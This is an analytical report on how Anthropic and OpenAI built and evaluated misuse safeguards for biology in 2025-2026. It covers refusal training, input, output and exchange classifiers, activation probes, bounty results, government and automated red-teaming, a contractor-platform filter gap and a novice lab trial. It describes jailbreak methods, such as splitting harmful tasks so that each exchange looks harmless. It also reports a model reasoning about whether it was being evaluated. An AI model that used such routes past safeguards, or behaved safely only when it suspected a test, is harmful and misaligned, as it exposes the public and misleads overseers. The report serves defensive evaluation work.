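Here *s* measures how well answer *i* complies with the safety policy and *h* measures how helpful it is, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a detailed answer to a dangerous question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation that leaves out the dangerous steps might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to give as much help as the policy allows. A minor violation of the policy loses a smaller share of the reward than a serious one.

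To test this change, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The version with safe completions was safer when a request could have been innocent or harmful, and about equally safe when the request was openly malicious. On a separate set of 620 prompts related to biological risk, the two versions were about equally safe, but the safe answers from the version with safe completions were more helpful by roughly half a point on a four-point scale.

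The comparison between GPT-5's reasoning model and o3 was more favourable to safe completions. GPT-5 was safer on the biology prompts, and a grading model rated 14.7% of its unsafe answers as carrying a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% for o3. But the two models differed in much more than their safety training. In the controlled comparison, safe completions led to milder failures and more helpful answers in biology, but not to fewer failures.

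These tests are also weak evidence of how the models handle determined attackers. The 9,000 prompts came from ordinary traffic, so nobody had revised them to defeat the models under test. When people did attack GPT-5, the gain over o3 looked smaller. In one exercise, OpenAI asked red-teamers who held or were pursuing doctorates to create harmful biology conversations, and the red-teamers judged GPT-5 safer in 60% of comparisons. In another, the aim was to extract the most complete answers possible, and the two models revealed similar amounts, with o3 often revealing slightly more. A prototype monitor was running during both exercises, which may have hidden some of the difference.

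Tests with known jailbreaks can be especially misleading. OpenAI added such jailbreaks to harmful requests on subjects such as violence and crime, and GPT-5's reasoning model responded safely at least 99.5% of the time in every category. But testers from the UK AI Security Institute still got past the same model's refusals. OpenAI would therefore have struggled to meet its own standard with a case based only on GPT-5's training.

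Researchers were still repeating the criticism in 2026. *ALTSTEER* (2026), which proposes a way to steer refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives, describes safety centred on refusal as potentially "shallow and brittle". It takes that judgement from work published in 2025 and adds no new test of it.

### Testing the advantages of classifiers

Six features of classifiers might explain why they were easier to evidence. Each one helps with something that Anthropic's ASL-3 deployment standard required.

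| Possible advantage | ASL-3 criterion it serves |
|---|---|
| A classifier has one narrow task, so a developer can count its errors | Defence in depth, for which Anthropic gave high overall recall as its example |
| A developer can move the threshold for blocking and measure the cost in false positives | Defence in depth, for the same reason |
| Evidence gathered with one main model can partly carry over to the next | Red-teaming |
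| A developer can patch a classifier without retraining the main model | Rapid remediation |
| A classifier's flags provide evidence after release | Monitoring |
| A classifier adds a layer to refusal training | Defence in depth |

A developer can also count a trained model's errors, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT agent, but this takes more work than testing a classifier. Experts can label a fixed set of conversations once, and the developer can score every new version of a classifier against those labels. A main model writes new answers for each test, and someone has to judge them. In the 9,000-prompt comparison by Yuan and colleagues, each model wrote four answers to every prompt, or about 36,000 per model, and a language model graded them. Their evidence about training therefore depended on the grader's ability to tell safe answers from unsafe ones, which is itself a classifier's task.

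Specialisation also seems to improve performance. Sharma and colleagues compared their classifiers, fine-tuned from the small Claude 3.5 Haiku, with the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was given only instructions. The fine-tuned classifiers blocked more attacks, caused fewer unnecessary refusals and cost less to run. But even a specialised task can be difficult. In a deliberately hard test, more than a third of the flags from OpenAI's reasoning monitor were wrong.

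The adjustable threshold is a clearer advantage. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their input and output classifiers and chose the one that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on false positives. One limit was an increase of no more than 0.5 percentage points on a collection of ordinary conversations. OpenAI instead required its topical classifier to catch at least 95% of biology content. A developer that wants a more cautious main model has to change the training, rerun it, and then find out how much less useful the model has become.

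A developer can predict fairly accurately how a stricter threshold will affect its customers, but much less accurately how well it will stop a new attacker. Ordinary users are not trying to deceive the classifier, so a large sample of their conversations gives a reliable false-positive rate. The recall figure, however, covers only the attacks in the test set.

GPT-5 is the clearest case of evidence carrying over, because OpenAI reused ChatGPT agent's monitors and their test scores. OpenAI still had to test the new models' training, and the results could not have been predicted from earlier ones. OpenAI reported that the smaller version of GPT-5's reasoning model responded safely to the experts' hard prompts 93.6% of the time, slightly more often than the larger version.

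Reusing the scores saved work, but OpenAI had to assume that the monitors would be as accurate on GPT-5's answers as on ChatGPT agent's. That assumption is less safe when the main model is more capable. For example, Anthropic's automated tests for Claude Opus 4 left out disguised prompts that a helpful-only model could not answer. If that model was weaker than Opus 4, some of those prompts might have worked on Opus 4, and the classifiers would then have faced attacks that the tests did not include.

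Fast patching is the advantage of classifiers with the best direct evidence. Anthropic had shown that it could build a new classifier in under an hour, although evaluating and deploying it took longer. A company that retrains its main model also has to check everything else the model does. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that adds newly discovered jailbreaks to the training data for both its main model and its classifiers and updates them all every 24 hours. But Anthropic had found that training a main model against successful attacks did not reliably protect it in other settings. Even with a classifier, each patch produces a system that earlier testers never attacked, so their results only partly apply to it.

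A classifier's flags can reveal an attack in progress. OpenAI reports that in tests of GPT-5 on Gray Swan's platform, the system blocked people trying to jailbreak it every four messages on average. Someone developing an attack on the live product would probably also be flagged repeatedly. If an attack succeeds against the main model, the harmful answer looks like any other unless something else examines it.

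But a classifier that misses an attack doesn't produce a flag either. A fall in flags could mean that attackers have given up or that they have found a way through, so Anthropic ran more powerful classifiers on conversations afterwards. These classifiers don't have to block anything, so a developer that relied on training for protection could use them too. Flags are therefore a stronger reason to monitor a model with classifiers than to block attacks with them.

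Anthropic's rules gave it a further reason to add a safeguard separate from refusal training. The ASL-3 standard called for a series of layers, and refusal training was already part of the ASL-2 standard, so more of it would have strengthened a layer Anthropic already had. Test results suggest that a separate layer was valuable. In the prototype's bounty programme, none of the high-scoring reports that Sharma and colleagues examined used established universal jailbreaks that work on models without classifiers. OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5 flagged the output of most of the UK institute's jailbreaks that had overcome the model's own refusals.

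Classifiers are also easier to turn off for trusted users because they are separate from the model. Anthropic could exempt a vetted laboratory from its classifiers without building another version of Claude, which helped it address the standard's criterion for trusted users. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT agent itself to withhold detailed help with dual-use biology, so turning off the monitors alone would probably not have given scientists the answers they needed.

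### How ChatGPT agent's layers might combine

OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT agent show how much a second layer could add. On the experts' hard prompts, the main model responded unsafely 12.1% of the time. The monitors would stop an unsafe answer only if the topical classifier recognised it as biology and the reasoning monitor then judged it dangerous. Their recalls were 0.960 and 0.838. If each system's failures were independent of the others', the share of hard prompts that produced an unsafe answer and got it past the monitors would be:

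$$0.121 \times (1 - 0.960 \times 0.838) \approx 0.024$$

The monitors would therefore reduce the share of successful prompts from 12.1% to about 2.4%. Most of the remaining failures are prompts that the reasoning monitor misses. If OpenAI had run it on every conversation, without the topical classifier screening them first, the share would have been about 2.0%. By this estimate, the two-stage design uses less compute but lets through four more prompts per thousand.

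The result is sensitive to the reasoning monitor's recall. If attackers found disguises that halved recall to 0.419, about 7.2% of hard prompts would succeed. The main model would be no weaker, but the monitors would be half as useful.

These percentages are only illustrative, because OpenAI measured the three systems on different material. It tested the topical classifier on ordinary traffic, where biology is easier to recognise than in a disguised attack. It tested the reasoning monitor on deliberately hard cases, so the monitor's recall on a typical dangerous answer could be higher than 0.838.

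The assumption of independence is an even bigger problem, because disguising a request may help it get past both the main model and the monitors. The success rate would remain 12.1% if every prompt that got past the model also got past the monitors, and would fall to zero if the monitors caught everything the model missed. The published figures do not show where the true rate lies between these limits.

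Whether even a 2.4% success rate is acceptable depends on what an attacker needs. Someone who tried 30 unrelated prompts would have a slightly better than even chance of getting at least one unsafe answer. Someone who needed unsafe answers to ten questions in a row would have less than one chance in a trillion if failures were independent. But they are not independent under a universal jailbreak, which works on one question after another, so this reassuring estimate is least reliable for that kind of attack. One of the UK institute's jailbreaks for GPT-5 got past every layer.

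### Objections to the evidence

Classifiers produce more evidence than robustness training, but that evidence may be poor, partly because test sets become outdated. OpenAI's reported recall fell between April and July 2025, when it tested on harder material. A company that kept using the easier test set could report high recall while attackers were already using methods the set didn't cover. Tests of main models also become outdated. OpenAI planned to stop publishing its older test for disallowed content because recent models passed it almost perfectly, so it no longer provided a useful signal.

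A failed search for jailbreaks is also limited evidence that a system is secure. None of the 183 active participants in Anthropic's first bounty programme found a universal jailbreak. Even if they had been a random sample of everyone who might attack the system with similar effort, their failure would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with about one such person in 60 being able to find one. A product with millions of users could attract many more than 60 attackers, and only one of them would have to publish a working method for others to use it. Someone did find a universal jailbreak a few weeks later in Anthropic's public challenge, which tested different classifiers.

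The participants were not a random sample, so their results could overstate or understate how often attackers would succeed. Anthropic had chosen many of them for their experience, which should have made them more successful than most attackers. But people who sell jailbreaks or plan serious crimes are unlikely to join a bounty programme.

A classifier may also judge each question in a harmless-looking series correctly and still miss their combined purpose. Participants in the first bounty programme tried splitting harmful tasks into innocent-looking parts, and an attacker could spread those parts over many conversations or accounts. Better recall on individual exchanges would not solve this, since no single exchange has to contain anything forbidden. Training the main model would not fully solve it either. Safe completions might help somewhat by limiting the practical detail in each answer,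 but the model still has access only to the current conversation.

Because classifiers were easier to measure, companies could also put less effort into the main model. A manager deciding whether to launch can act on a classifier's recall, while an improvement in the main model's judgement may be hard to measure. Over time, a company might put its best people on the filter and accept a main model that depends on it. That dependence would matter whenever the filter was missing. Anthropic acknowledged that its output classifiers could go down, and said it would treat any resulting period of harmful answers as worse than one in which a universal jailbreak was available. Someone who stole the model's weights could also run the model without the classifiers, although they could cheaply remove refusal training too.

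This last objection is about incentives, and the public record doesn't show how either company divided its researchers' time. The release of GPT-5 is some evidence against it, because OpenAI changed the main model's safety training even though it could reuse its monitors. A company can use a classifier to support a release and still improve the model behind it. It is harder for outsiders to tell whether the company does so after the release has gone well.

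### What a sound showing needs

Some of these weaknesses come from how developers collect and present evidence, and outsiders had proposed better methods by the time of both activations. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for developers. The developer first states what its safeguards must achieve, against whom and under what assumptions. It then describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, and plans regular reassessment. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan together are sufficient.

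The institute recommends that third parties either gather some of the evidence or assess the developer's own. It also asks developers to plan for maintenance safeguards, which keep the other protections effective as attacks change. Anthropic and OpenAI followed much of this outline, but neither published a limit on acceptable risk, so outsiders could not check either company's final decision.

The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* later introduced a more demanding proposal, an example safety case by Clymer and colleagues, who include several of the institute's staff. In this example, the developer measures how long it takes to get dangerous help out of the whole system. Experts write a set of requests that represent what an attacker would need to know. Red-teamers try to get them answered, and the developer plots the number of requests each person has got answered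 against the time spent. The developer tests account bans separately, then adds the time an attacker would lose to being banned and opening new accounts.

The developer then compares that time with the benefit of using the model. Suppose a project would take a novice 1,000 hours without AI and 600 hours with an unguarded model. If getting past the safeguards takes 50 hours, the guarded model still saves 350 hours. If it takes 450 hours, the novice would do better without the model. Clymer and colleagues combine estimates like these with a judgement about how many people would be willing to spend each amount of time to estimate the additional risk from releasing the model. Many of the inputs are expert guesses, so the final number may look more precise than it is. But the developer has to state its guesses, and a critic can change one and see whether the conclusion still holds.

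The published evidence from 2025 covers only part of this calculation. Participants who completed Anthropic's public challenge spent 50 hours on average, but the company did not estimate how many hours a working jailbreak would save a weapon-maker. The specialists who tested GPT-5's API spent about 127 hours per report that OpenAI considered practically useful for weapons development, and OpenAI said its monitor would have blocked even those reports. Without an estimate of the time saved, a reader cannot tell whether the effort would be worthwhile for an attacker.

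Clymer and colleagues also list the claims that must hold for the red-team results to be reliable. The requests must represent what attackers would really ask. The red-teamers must be at least as competent as the novices they stand in for, with similar resources and strong incentives. The safeguards tested must be no stronger than those in the product, so that the test does not overstate the product's protection.

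Participants in Anthropic's largest human trials attacked larger and stricter classifiers than the ones that guarded Claude Opus 4, so those trials did not test the deployed safeguards. OpenAI's red-teamers attacked early versions of ChatGPT agent's monitors, so their results should understate the final system's strength, unless later patches created new weaknesses.

Another claim in the safety case is that the main model behaves the same way in tests as it will in use. This could be a particular problem for evidence about training. OpenAI reported that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that GPT-5's reasoning model regularly reasoned about the purpose of its evaluations. If a model was more careful to refuse when it suspected a test, its safety scores would overstate how well it protected the public. Apollo's tests concerned deception, not biology, so they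 do not show that this happened with dangerous requests. Adding a classifier would not by itself solve the problem, since OpenAI's monitor was also a reasoning model.

This method doesn't require a classifier. Clymer and colleagues list refusal training alongside classifiers, identity checks, bans and bounties, and judge the combination by how long it holds. A developer that relied on its main model's training could run the same exercise and would pass if the model held out long enough. Classifiers make the exercise easier to repeat and its failures easier to fix, but the whole system still has to meet the same standard.

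Under the safety case, approval at launch is also temporary. The red team keeps searching after release, using social media, black markets and newly published jailbreaks, and the developer updates its risk estimate with the findings. Clymer and colleagues assume the developer needs a month to notice and correct a problem. It therefore has to estimate how much risk could build up over the following month if its safeguards suddenly stopped working, and act before the total could exceed its risk limit. Anthropic had set itself a similar time limit of 30 days, but it published no estimate of the harm that could occur in that time.

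## Mid-2025 to 2026: weaknesses found and classifiers redesigned

When Anthropic and OpenAI released their first models under the stronger safeguards, nobody knew how well the classifiers would withstand persistent attacks by skilled people. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) partly answered this question by describing how red-teamers had got past the earlier design and how the team had rebuilt it.

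### The gap between question and answer

The earlier design used one classifier to read the user's messages and another to read only the model's answers. Red-teamers learned to arrange conversations so that the messages and answers each looked harmless alone but were harmful together.

Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. In 695,000 queries, participants found 13 such vulnerabilities. Four of them worked on all eight questions. The people who found those four reported spending 27 hours on average.

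The attacks also made the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested two of them on Claude Opus 4 with GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. The model's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so the first attack removed most of the model's advantage over guessing and the second removed about half. The researchers found this variation worrying because it suggested that attackers could develop methods that reduced the model's capability even less.

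### One classifier for the whole exchange

Anthropic replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. It checks the request first, then keeps checking as the main model writes. The team did not need a new training method because its existing input classifiers worked well in this role.

Bounty participants found two high-risk vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries against the new design. One vulnerability worked on all eight questions, and the participant who found it reported spending 100 hours on it. But the exchange classifier needed about 50% more computation than the old pair of classifiers, because a larger model now processed the answers.

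To reduce compute, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier first, which used about a third as much as the larger one. It screened all traffic and passed about 10% to the larger classifier, which made the decision. As in OpenAI's two-stage monitor for ChatGPT agent, a false alarm at the first stage only led to a second check, so Anthropic could set that stage to flag traffic very readily. Unlike OpenAI's first stage, which screened for biology, Anthropic's screened for signs of an attack.

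The two-stage system used 5.4 times less computation than the single exchange classifier. Much of the reduction came from a newer underlying model and more efficient software, since the updated second-stage classifier alone used about a third of the exchange classifier's computation. Participants found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost exactly the same rate as for the exchange classifier. None of the five got the model to answer every question in about as much detail as an unguarded model would. However, Cunningham and colleagues disclosed in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

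### Reading the model's internal activity

By then the first stage accounted for about 77% of the remaining cost, because it had to read every message. Anthropic found a much cheaper replacement in calculations that the main model performs anyway. As a language model processes each token, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

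$$z_t = W^{\top}\psi_t + b, \qquad p_t = \sigma(z_t)$$

Here *ψ* contains the activations from every layer of the model at token *t*, and *W* and *b* are the weights and a constant that the probe learns in training. The function *σ* converts the score *z* into the probability that the exchange is harmful, with a score of zero giving a probability of one half.

Single tokens can produce misleading spikes. During training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the score over the most recent *M* tokens, and found that 16 worked best:

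$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

Suppose 15 harmless tokens each score −4 and one odd word scores 6. On its own, that word would give a probability of harm above 99%. The average over all 16 is about −3.4, or a probability of about 3%. Harmful text still raises the average because it scores high on many tokens in a row. In use, the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, so it needs to store only one number.

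Anthropic also changed how much each token counts in training. It had trained the original output classifier to estimate, from the first word, whether the complete answer would turn out to be harmful. The probe's training instead multiplies the penalty at each token by a weight:

$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar{z}_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'}\exp(\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau)}$$

The constant *τ* controls how strongly the weight favours high scores. Tokens that the probe scores as harmless have almost no weight, so the penalty for giving a harmless opening low scores is small, even if the answer later becomes dangerous. A confident alarm during a harmless answer is penalised heavily because its weight is large. This suits a system in which one alarm ends the answer. In tests, the averaging and the weighting each reduced the share of successful attacks, and using both reduced it most.

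Cunningham and colleagues calculated that a probe for a 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, about 1.4% of attacks got past the probe. The probe did almost as well as the larger of the two classifiers from the two-stage system, though it flagged more harmless scientific questions. Averaging the probe's scores with that classifier's worked better than using either alone or combining the two classifiers. The larger classifier's scores correlated less with the probe's than with the smaller classifier's, so the probe was more likely to catch what the larger classifier missed. However, none of these attacks had been written to deceive a probe.

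### The final system

In the final design, a probe reads every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Anthropic ran this system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025. It flagged 0.05% of queries and used over 40 times less computation than the single exchange classifier. Bounty participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking it. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, and no attack that got the model to answer all eight questions in half the detail an unguarded model would give.

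| System | Computation (old design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues compared the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Anthropic had reported a year earlier. That comparison overstates the redesign's benefit. The older figure came from a sample of only 5,000 conversations and from classifiers limited to chemical weapons. Anthropic's later version of the old design refused 0.073% of real traffic, so most of the improvement came before the redesign. The final system also refused more than either intermediate system, and its clear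 advantage is that it uses less compute.

Restrictions that affect users little on average can still affect a few heavily. The Next Web reported that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with pathogen information during a hantavirus outbreak. Anthropic chose broad restrictions for Claude Fable 5, a more capable model it released in 2026. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design go to another model, Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that this made Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development, and said it would offer vetted researchers another means of access.

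### How much 13, two, five and one can show

The apparent steady progress in the vulnerability counts rests on very small numbers. Participants found 15 high-risk vulnerabilities across the old design and the single exchange classifier, two of them in the exchange classifier. The exchange classifier received 24.5% of the queries, so it would be expected to have between three and four of the 15 if the two designs were equally strong. If every query had the same independent chance of success, it would have two or fewer about one time in four by chance.

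The same calculation gives about one in seven for the final system against the old design. Between the final system and the two-stage one, a gap at least this large would appear about half the time, so the data are almost no evidence that either is more robust.

The evidence is stronger when the results for the three newer systems are combined. Together they had eight high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old design. Chance would produce a gap that large only about 4% or 5% of the time, so it is reasonable to believe that reading the question and answer together helped. But the calculation assumes that queries are independent, when one talented participant may send thousands of related attempts and find several weaknesses. The true uncertainty is therefore greater than these figures suggest.

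The failure to find a universal jailbreak in the final system is even weaker evidence. Participants found four in 695,000 queries against the old design. At that rate, the 198,000 queries against the final system would produce about one, with roughly a one-in-three chance of producing none, so the final system could be no more resistant to universal jailbreaks than the old one.

Conditions also changed between the tests. The classifiers guarded different Claude models, although Cunningham and colleagues thought this mattered little. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria, and raised the top reward to $35,000. These changes should have helped the attackers, so the newer systems may have improved more than the counts show.

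### What outside testers found

Government testers sometimes broke safeguards that bounty participants could not. The UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes as a summary of two years of testing. The time needed to find these jailbreaks had risen sharply for some systems. An expert needed ten minutes to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse with a publicly known method. For another model, released six months later, the expert needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new attack.

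This is a 40-fold increase, but it comes from comparing only two systems, and seven hours is still one day's work. The institute expected a novice to need far longer. Its testers may also have had advantages that ordinary attackers lack. When the institute tested OpenAI's biological safeguards, for instance, OpenAI supplied versions of its models with some protections removed.

The institute's results also complicate Anthropic's argument that jailbreaks usually make a model's answers worse. The institute reported that its universal jailbreaks extracted information almost as accurate as a similarly capable model without safeguards would have given. Both can be true if most jailbreaks are crude and experts find the ones that keep answers accurate, but a careful attacker needs only one of those.

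In a December talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the institute's red team said that his team needed about five hours to break one model's protections against biological misuse and about ten minutes to break its protections against other harms (Davies, 2025). Among the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. In a competition that the institute ran with Gray Swan, differences in general capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack. Davies attributed the large improvements to companies' deliberate investment in separate classifiers and robustness training. The contrast within a single model is good evidence that this investment worked where companies applied it and did little elsewhere.

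In July 2026, FAR.AI compared companies directly in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It built a tool to combine known jailbreak techniques automatically, sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models, and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or cybersecurity.

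FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find one this way. It jailbroke Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300, and for $58 it developed an attack on xAI's Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain. Anthropic and OpenAI had thus made known techniques much less useful against their models, but an attacker who failed against those models could switch to Gemini or Grok.

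The $14,000 figure is for an attacker who puts in little effort and uses FAR.AI's tool. FAR.AI withheld some attacks from the test and warned that a skilled person who learned from each attempt could probably find many more ways past the safeguards. For some models, such expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

### Automated attackers

That kind of skill was becoming easier to automate. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government testers built a system that improved attacks step by step and used it to turn a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one. (CAISI is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.) Anthropic used the result to strengthen its safeguards.

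Anthropic then built its own automated red-teaming system. In an October 2026 update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company compared the system with participants in its biological weapons bounties between April and September. Both worked on the same eight questions against three generations of classifiers that Anthropic had used in its products, for a total of 24 combinations of question and classifier. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 and matched it in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

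The comparison went question by question, so it does not show that one method worked on all eight. Anthropic also ran the test itself and had not yet published the details. Even so, the result weakens the main evidence for the January design, which was that bounty participants had spent over 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Attackers with a comparable tool could search much faster than the participants did. Anthropic benefits too, since it can now test a new classifier in two days and repair it before release. Who gains more depends on whether outsiders can build equally good tools and how quickly Anthropic's monitoring would detect their attempts.

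OpenAI also used automated attacks, and put more of its effort into the main model. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, OpenAI reported that new training made the model significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. It had also trained Astra to be more cautious about dual-use subjects with users its systems flagged as high-risk. The figures in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* are for cybersecurity. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and a gain in cybersecurity may not carry over to biology. OpenAI still used classifiers alongside the training. For GPT-5.6, it had added classifiers that detect cyber misuse from the model's activations, as Anthropic's probe does, and for Astra it improved its safeguards' ability to use context from across conversations.

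### Classifiers in daily use

In May 2025, Anthropic predicted that effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on no more than 10–20% of days. Later evidence suggests this was too pessimistic. In its first Risk Report, published in February 2026, Anthropic said it had not become aware of any since the launch. More than 100 people a month had been attacking the classifiers through its bounty programme, for rewards of up to $45,000.

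Anthropic took longer than it had hoped to fix jailbreaks that bounty participants and outside testers reported privately, and it was still working on the most recent one. It also gave lower priority to searching past conversations for jailbreaks with its more powerful classifiers, because it had not found the results useful enough to act on. Anthropic therefore depended more on bounties and threat intelligence firms, and it admitted that those firms might not have reached the places where people trade jailbreaks.

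The number of people exempt from the classifiers was also growing. One large life sciences company could exempt up to 10,000 users, and a few hundred other people had exemptions. Anthropic was willing to serve models without the classifiers to US government users with secret or top secret clearance. From November 2025, it exempted only those employees of large organisations who could show a need, rather than the whole organisation.

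A much larger gap went unnoticed from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes Anthropic's August 2026 disclosure that its biological classifiers had not run on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of those vendors could not have screened out even an unsophisticated attacker. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging.

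Anthropic later had another Claude model search all the contractors' messages for dangerous biology. It marked 1,197 conversations as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from red-teaming. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, but said the discovery made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us". It also raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low.

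The red-teaming could not have revealed this failure, because the testers attacked classifiers that were running. Cunningham and colleagues had warned that faults in the surrounding software can get around a classifier as well as a jailbreak can, and recommended testing the complete system wherever a company deploys it. On the same contractor platforms, a few people also exploited a flaw to reach models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks they had access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no classifiers blocking its answers on biology. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and cut off access within 90 minutes.

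## 2026: uncertain thresholds and rewritten commitments

Anthropic had already rewritten the policy behind the classifiers by the time it discovered the gap on its contractor platforms. It published version 3.0 of the policy on 24 February 2026, with an account of what had and had not worked since 2023.

Anthropic counted the ASL-3 safeguards as a success. It had run them at a reasonable cost, and it said the policy had led it to develop classifiers. The thresholds had worked less well. Anthropic's models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that they were safe because they lacked the relevant knowledge. But passing did not establish that the risk was high, as Ho and Berg had also argued. Anthropic called this situation the "zone of ambiguity".

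Activating safeguards as a precaution had settled what Anthropic should do with its own models, but it did not produce the evidence the company had hoped to take to governments and other developers. Anthropic could tell them only that it could not rule out a danger, which it admitted was a weak case for industry-wide action. It also found that US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and that federal discussions of safety had made little progress.

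### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Anthropic had supported a trial that could have provided stronger evidence. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes how 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks of summer 2025 in a fully equipped laboratory. They attempted five tasks that together model how a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them objectives but no protocols, and participants had to work out which materials they needed.

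The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet together with models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial examined the danger that classifiers are meant to address rather than how well they work. The models included Claude Opus 4, for which Anthropic had activated ASL-3 a month before the trial began.

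The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a stand-in virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues then divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

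So few people finished the core tasks that the main comparison was not very informative. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results from all five tasks in an analysis they had not originally planned. They estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Models may therefore have reduced the chance of success, though the estimated probability of some benefit was 85.5%. In its 2025 planning trial, Anthropic had treated an uplift of up to 2.8, slightly above the top of this interval, as acceptable. But that figure was a ratio of scores for written plans, and nobody has shown how such scores translate into success in a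 laboratory.

The trial is good evidence that these models did not transform what an average novice could do in eight weeks, but weaker evidence about a determined attacker. Participants had at most 156 hours, while Anthropic's threat model allowed up to a year. Two-fifths of those with models never uploaded an image to one, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model. This could mean that models teach practical skills poorly or that the participants had not learned to use them well. In other respects, the participants had easier work than an attacker would, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some tasks.

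The models were also out of date by the time the results appeared in February 2026. Hong and colleagues warned against treating the trial as a worst-case estimate, partly because newer systems made fewer of the errors in analysing genetic sequences that had held participants back. Anthropic said more generally that trials of this kind take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. The results would not have changed its decision in May 2025 either, since an interval that extends to 2.62 does not obviously rule out a significant benefit.

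### What Anthropic stopped promising

Under its earlier policies, Anthropic had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other companies did. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, attributes this change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the cautious developer could no longer do safety research at the frontier.

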